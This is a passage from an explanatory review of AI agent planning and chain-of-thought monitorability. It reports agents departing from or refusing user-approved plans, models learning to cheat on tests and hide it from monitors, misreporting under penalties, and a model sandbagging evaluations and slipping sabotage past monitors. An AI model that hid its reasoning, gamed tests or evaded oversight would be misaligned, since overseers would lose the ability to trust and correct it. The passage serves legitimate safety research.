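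Bad plans might still be hard to spot even if a better model wrote fewer of them. When Oota and colleagues had a judge model rate plans for household tasks, its ratings hardly predicted success, with correlations no higher than 0.18. The flaw in the currency plan also depended on how the software converts steps into actions, which users can't tell from the wording of a step. One suggestion from He and colleagues is to show the predicted action beside each step while people edit.

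Even with a correct plan, the assistant reached the wrong result in 235 of 717 cases, nearly always because it filled in a detail wrongly or failed to produce a valid action. On the trip task, it often picked an itinerary that didn't fit the request. Letting people check each action raised success on that task from about 5% to about 23%, a larger gain than editing the plan produced on any task. People who took part in both stages had a higher workload, and nobody could go back to the plan once execution had begun.

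Mozannar and colleagues first tested Magentic-UI with simulated users. On 162 questions that required research with tools, the agent succeeded 30.3% of the time alone and 51.9% with a simulated user, a language model that had seen a person's written solution. Besides commenting on plans, this user helped when the agent got stuck and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of feedback on plans.

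The researchers then watched 12 people use the system for an hour each. The participants often edited plans before execution, usually to add a preference. Four said the agent followed plans faithfully, while three were disappointed that it hadn't followed their changes. One of those three said "it seemed like it had a set idea of what it wanted to do". Another participant noticed that the agent wasn't using an aquarium's official website to look up ticket prices, but trusted the answer anyway. The study collected opinions and didn't measure whether editing improved the results.

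### When an agent should leave the plan

Sometimes the person would want the agent to depart from the plan. If the shop has sold out of the charger, the agent can't carry out the step and should ask about a substitute. GPT-5 mini may also have been right to skip reproduction when a bug report already made the fault clear. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend treating low compliance as a warning, but not training agents to maximise compliance.

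An agent can reasonably depart from an approved plan if it has since learned something that would have changed the person's mind, such as that a product is sold out. Devstral-small's refusal to patch first wasn't justified in this way, even if its own order was better, because nothing had happened during the task to count against the instruction. An agent that already objects to an edit should say so before the person accepts the plan.

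When Magentic-UI's orchestrator judges that the plan needs to change, it returns to the planning stage and asks the user to approve a new version. This process doesn't report departures from the plan that the orchestrator fails to detect.

A useful report would name the step, give the observation that blocked it and state what the agent proposes to do instead. The delivery robot might write, "I couldn't do step 2, take the lift, because the panel shows 'out of order'. I propose taking the corridor." The report should also mark any step that the person wrote or changed, since those steps are the most likely to contain preferences that the agent couldn't have inferred.

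An agent's report of how and why it departed from its plan is a self-explanation, so it can be false. Software could compare the plan with the record of actions, as Oota and colleagues' verifier does, to find departures the agent didn't report. It could also check that the observation the agent cites appears in the record. But an obstacle can be real without being the reason for the departure. To check the reason, an experimenter would have to rerun the agent from the same point without the obstacle, which is practical in a simulation or a copy of a code project but not in a live online shop.

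Asking about every departure from the plan would wear people out. Three of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI found it excessive to approve a new plan after requesting the change themselves, and six saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, though they did want to approve payments. Mozannar and colleagues have developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system asks the person about actions that are always irreversible, allows those that never are, and uses a language model to decide whether to ask about the rest. The same rule could apply to plans, so that the agent records every departure but asks only when the change can't be undone or overrides something the person wrote.

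## How training changes what explanations are worth

When people approve, reject or rewrite an agent's plans, the software can record what they did, and developers can train the next version of the agent on that record. If the training rewards the explanation, it may improve the agent's explanations without improving its plans, even though the record looks like useful data about what people want.

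### How approval can change only the words

Suppose the delivery robot has learned to speed past the office doors, because quick deliveries earn more reward. Its screen shows "I will take the corridor at full speed." People object, so the developers take off points whenever the text mentions speeding. Say that a fast delivery earns 10 points, a slow one earns 7 and the penalty is 5:

| What the robot does | What it writes | Reward without the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
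|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds | "At full speed" | 10 | 5 |
| Drives slowly | "Slowly" | 7 | 7 |
| Speeds | "Slowly" | 10 | 10 |

Without the penalty, the robot gains nothing by misreporting its speed. With it, the false report earns the most. Training gets there in small steps:

1. The robot's text and driving both vary a little from one delivery to the next.
2. A grader scores the text, and the delivery time earns its own reward.
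3. Training makes whatever came before a high total more likely.
4. Sentences about speeding become rare because they cost points, while speeding continues because it still earns them.
5. The graders see fewer objectionable sentences and conclude that the robot drives more safely.

This can happen without the robot intending to deceive anyone, but only if there is a route from its inputs to its wheels that bypasses the text. If the controller set the speed from the sentence alone, writing "slowly" would slow the robot down, and the best available reward would be 7. Viteri and colleagues blocked this route by removing the question before the model answered, but most language models still have it. Even without that route, "slowly" could come to mean "fast" in a private code, which is one reason researchers test for hidden codes.

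Edits can have the same effect. If people change the sentence to "I will drive slowly" and the developers train the robot to write the corrected version, the training examples show the words people wanted but not the driving they wanted. The developers could instead train the robot to match its driving to the corrected sentence, as Somov and colleagues did with checklists and decisions.

### Penalising a model for saying that it will cheat

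In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed that this happens in language models. They used reinforcement learning to train a model on programming tasks, where it could sometimes pass the tests by cheating instead of solving the problem. The model often mentioned the cheating in its reasoning chains, so a second model that read them could catch it. But when the researchers penalised the model for such reasoning, it eventually learned to cheat without mentioning it. They recommended that developers avoid putting strong pressure on reasoning chains, even if the model improves less as a result.

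Developers have broken this rule by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's discovery that some of its automated graders had received the reasoning chains of models in training. For one of these models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. Anthropic made a similar mistake that exposed the reasoning chains of three of its models in 8% of training episodes.

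OpenAI found no measurable change in the rewards its graders gave, and the models' chains of thought scored about as well as before on its test of how much they reveal. Redwood Research thought this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern, but described a kind of damage the checks could miss. If a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowered the reward only in those cases, that would be 15 attempts in a million, too few to shift an average. The model might still learn to stop mentioning it because the training runs are so large. Redwood put the chance of something like this at perhaps 3%.

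It also warned against focusing only on this mistake. Rewarding a model's final output can change its reasoning too, and developers sometimes train new models on text from older models whose reasoning was already unreliable.

### Why readable reasoning may not last

Researchers call an agent monitorable if a person or program can reliably detect mistakes and unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why reasoning chains have helped with this. The first is that models tend to write down what they are doing on easy tasks. The second is that hard tasks require them to, because a transformer computes each token in one pass from its early layers to its late ones, and a late result can get back to the early layers only as written text. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through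 the text at some point, although other reasoning can stay out of it.

They expect four developments to threaten this:

- More training on results alone could let the text drift away from ordinary English, since nothing in the reward keeps it readable.
- Developers might reward the chain directly, for example for being short or inoffensive.
- A reward for pleasant answers might also make the reasoning more pleasant, because many of the same weights produce both.
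- New architectures might let models do long reasoning in their activations, without writing it down.

Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend that companies show reasoning chains to users, because companies would then face pressure to make the chains look safe. Letting users edit the chains would presumably add to that pressure. They do not rule out all training on reasoning, since a large gain in safe behaviour might justify a small loss of monitorability. They want developers to measure monitorability during training and consider returning to an earlier version of a model if monitorability falls.

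OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the model reports that it is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's chains of thought are less likely to contain incriminating information, and it has more control over what it writes in them. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors.

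OpenAI points out that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that told the model to evade, and that the company found no sign of hidden messages in the chains. But the decline also appeared in OpenAI's standard evaluations, according to the technical documentation quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, an online commentary. OpenAI also points out that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol, though a model can behave better than its predecessor and still be harder to catch when it misbehaves.

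A model that can control its chain of thought can write reasoning that a grader will approve, so researchers measure this control. They give the model an arbitrary rule for its reasoning, such as not using the word "chromosome" while answering a genetics question. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in only 0.3% of chains 10,000 characters long. Forkast, a news site, gives later figures of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. These may not be comparable with the 0.3%, which applies to chains of one length.

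The cause is less clear. The study that The Decoder described found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers cut this control more than tenfold. But Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, report that reinforcement learning can increase it, as can training on text from other models. Perhaps the effect depends on the kind of training. Pachocki and colleagues also found that models with better initial training, and some with new architectures, can solve more problems without writing reasoning. They acknowledge that both measures are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

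Astra has a new architecture, a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly. It can therefore do more reasoning between written tokens, and that reasoning doesn't appear in the text. Safety experts in a Fortune report (2026) worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until none of the reasoning was readable.

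Later in September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that one of its guidelines is to keep automated graders from seeing the model's reasoning. This would prevent graders from directly rewarding reasoning they approve of, but rewards for outputs could still affect the chain of thought, and the guideline doesn't address model architecture. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

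### Rewarding a match instead of the content

Hiding the chain of thought from graders protects it from pressure to contain only acceptable content. Developers can also put training pressure to better use by rewarding an explanation for matching the behaviour, whatever it admits. A reward for acceptable content penalises a robot for writing "I will take the corridor at full speed", but a reward for matching gives it points if it does speed. Cheah and colleagues' reward for disclosing influences was a reward for matching.

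Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, proposed a version that needs no labels and no monitor. It rewards a chain for being informative about the model's own output. The model makes several attempts at the same prompt, and software calculates how probable each output would be after its own chain and after the others:

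reward = [ln p(output | prompt, own chain) − ln(average p(output | prompt, each chain in the group))] / length of the output

Suppose the delivery robot makes two attempts and takes the lift in one. If the probability of "lift" is 0.9 given the text from that attempt and 0.1 given the text from the other, the average is 0.5 and the reward, before dividing by length, is ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the robot ignores its text, both probabilities are equal and the reward is zero. The calculation is close to a test of causal faithfulness because it shows whether swapping one text for another would change the robot's behaviour.

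The training reward doesn't depend on whether the behaviour changes in the way the words describe, so a private code would earn as much as a readable explanation. An informative chain can also leave out what a monitor needs. The robot's text might fully determine the route but contain nothing about speed. Anwar and colleagues prove more generally that a chain can help a monitor that already has the prompt only if it is informative about the output, but that being informative isn't enough.

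A later paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), adds a penalty that grows as the model's outputs after a given chain of thought become less like the original model's. This discourages the model from giving old words new meanings.

To tell whether training has improved behaviour or only the description of it, researchers need a record of behaviour that doesn't depend on the text. For the delivery robot, a speed sensor on the wheels would be enough. If admissions of speeding become rare but the sensor still records speeding, the training has changed only the text. If admissions and recorded speeding both fall, the driving has improved. If the robot still speeds on some trips, its text for those trips should show it.

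Anwar and colleagues had such a record. Their model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote short programs that had to pass two visible tests, while a third stayed hidden. A program that passed only the visible tests counted as a cheat, for example by containing their answers instead of a general solution. The researchers first trained the model to pass the visible tests while fooling a monitor that read its chains of thought. They then trained a version that cheated often and hid it well with the new reward. The results, in per cent, were as follows.

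| Model | Programs that cheated | Programs that passed all tests | Cheats the monitor caught | False alarms on other programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Information reward only | 10.7 | 20.7 | 54.5 | 20.1 |
| Information reward and penalty | 26.6 | 48.6 | 37.4 | 3.9 |

The model cheated least when trained with the information reward alone, but about two-thirds of its programs neither cheated nor passed all the tests. It had apparently become much worse at the task. Adding the penalty prevented most of this decline.

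With both, undetected cheats fell from about 85 per 100 programs to about 17. Most of the improvement came from less cheating, since better detection alone would have left about 54 undetected. Anwar and colleagues distinguish "revelation", in which a model keeps its behaviour but starts to disclose it, from "replacement", in which both the reasoning and the behaviour change. Their reward doesn't favour either. Replacement is welcome when the old behaviour was cheating, but a model could also give up a good strategy that was hard to put into words.

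The method also repaired chains that other training had shortened. An AI judge rated chains from a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, for legibility and for coverage of the reasoning behind the answer, two measures proposed in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). Training for brevity lowered the average rating on difficult science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length, but it recovered only 24% of the loss on competition mathematics. These changes are small, and even the shortened chains scored well.

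In a summary of the work, Bakker and Anwar (2026) report that monitors got better at predicting unsafe responses from models with undamaged chains, and that those chains had more bearing on the final answers. The second result matters most for editing a chain, though it doesn't guarantee that the answer will follow a particular edit.

### Making inner states easier to read

Training can also affect how easily probes read an agent's activations. In a small experiment posted on an online forum, transformers moved around a grid and received only the pattern of nearby walls and their own moves, so they had to track their position internally. One model learned only to predict the next token, and another also learned to predict its own future internal state. The author then froze both models and trained a linear probe on each to read the position.

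The probe scored about 0.95 on the model that predicted its future and about 0.71 on the ordinary one. A more powerful probe couldn't recover the position from the ordinary model either, so that model seems to lack the information rather than hold it in a form the first probe couldn't read. The gap was wider in models four times larger. Two other ways of training a model to predict several steps ahead worked equally well, so the benefit doesn't depend on one method.

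This is one person's result on a toy task, and the experiment tested reading a state, not editing it. The model had to track its position to do the task, and hiding it would not have helped performance. The author notes that the experiment therefore gives no evidence about deception or hidden goals, which a model may have an incentive not to represent in a readable form.
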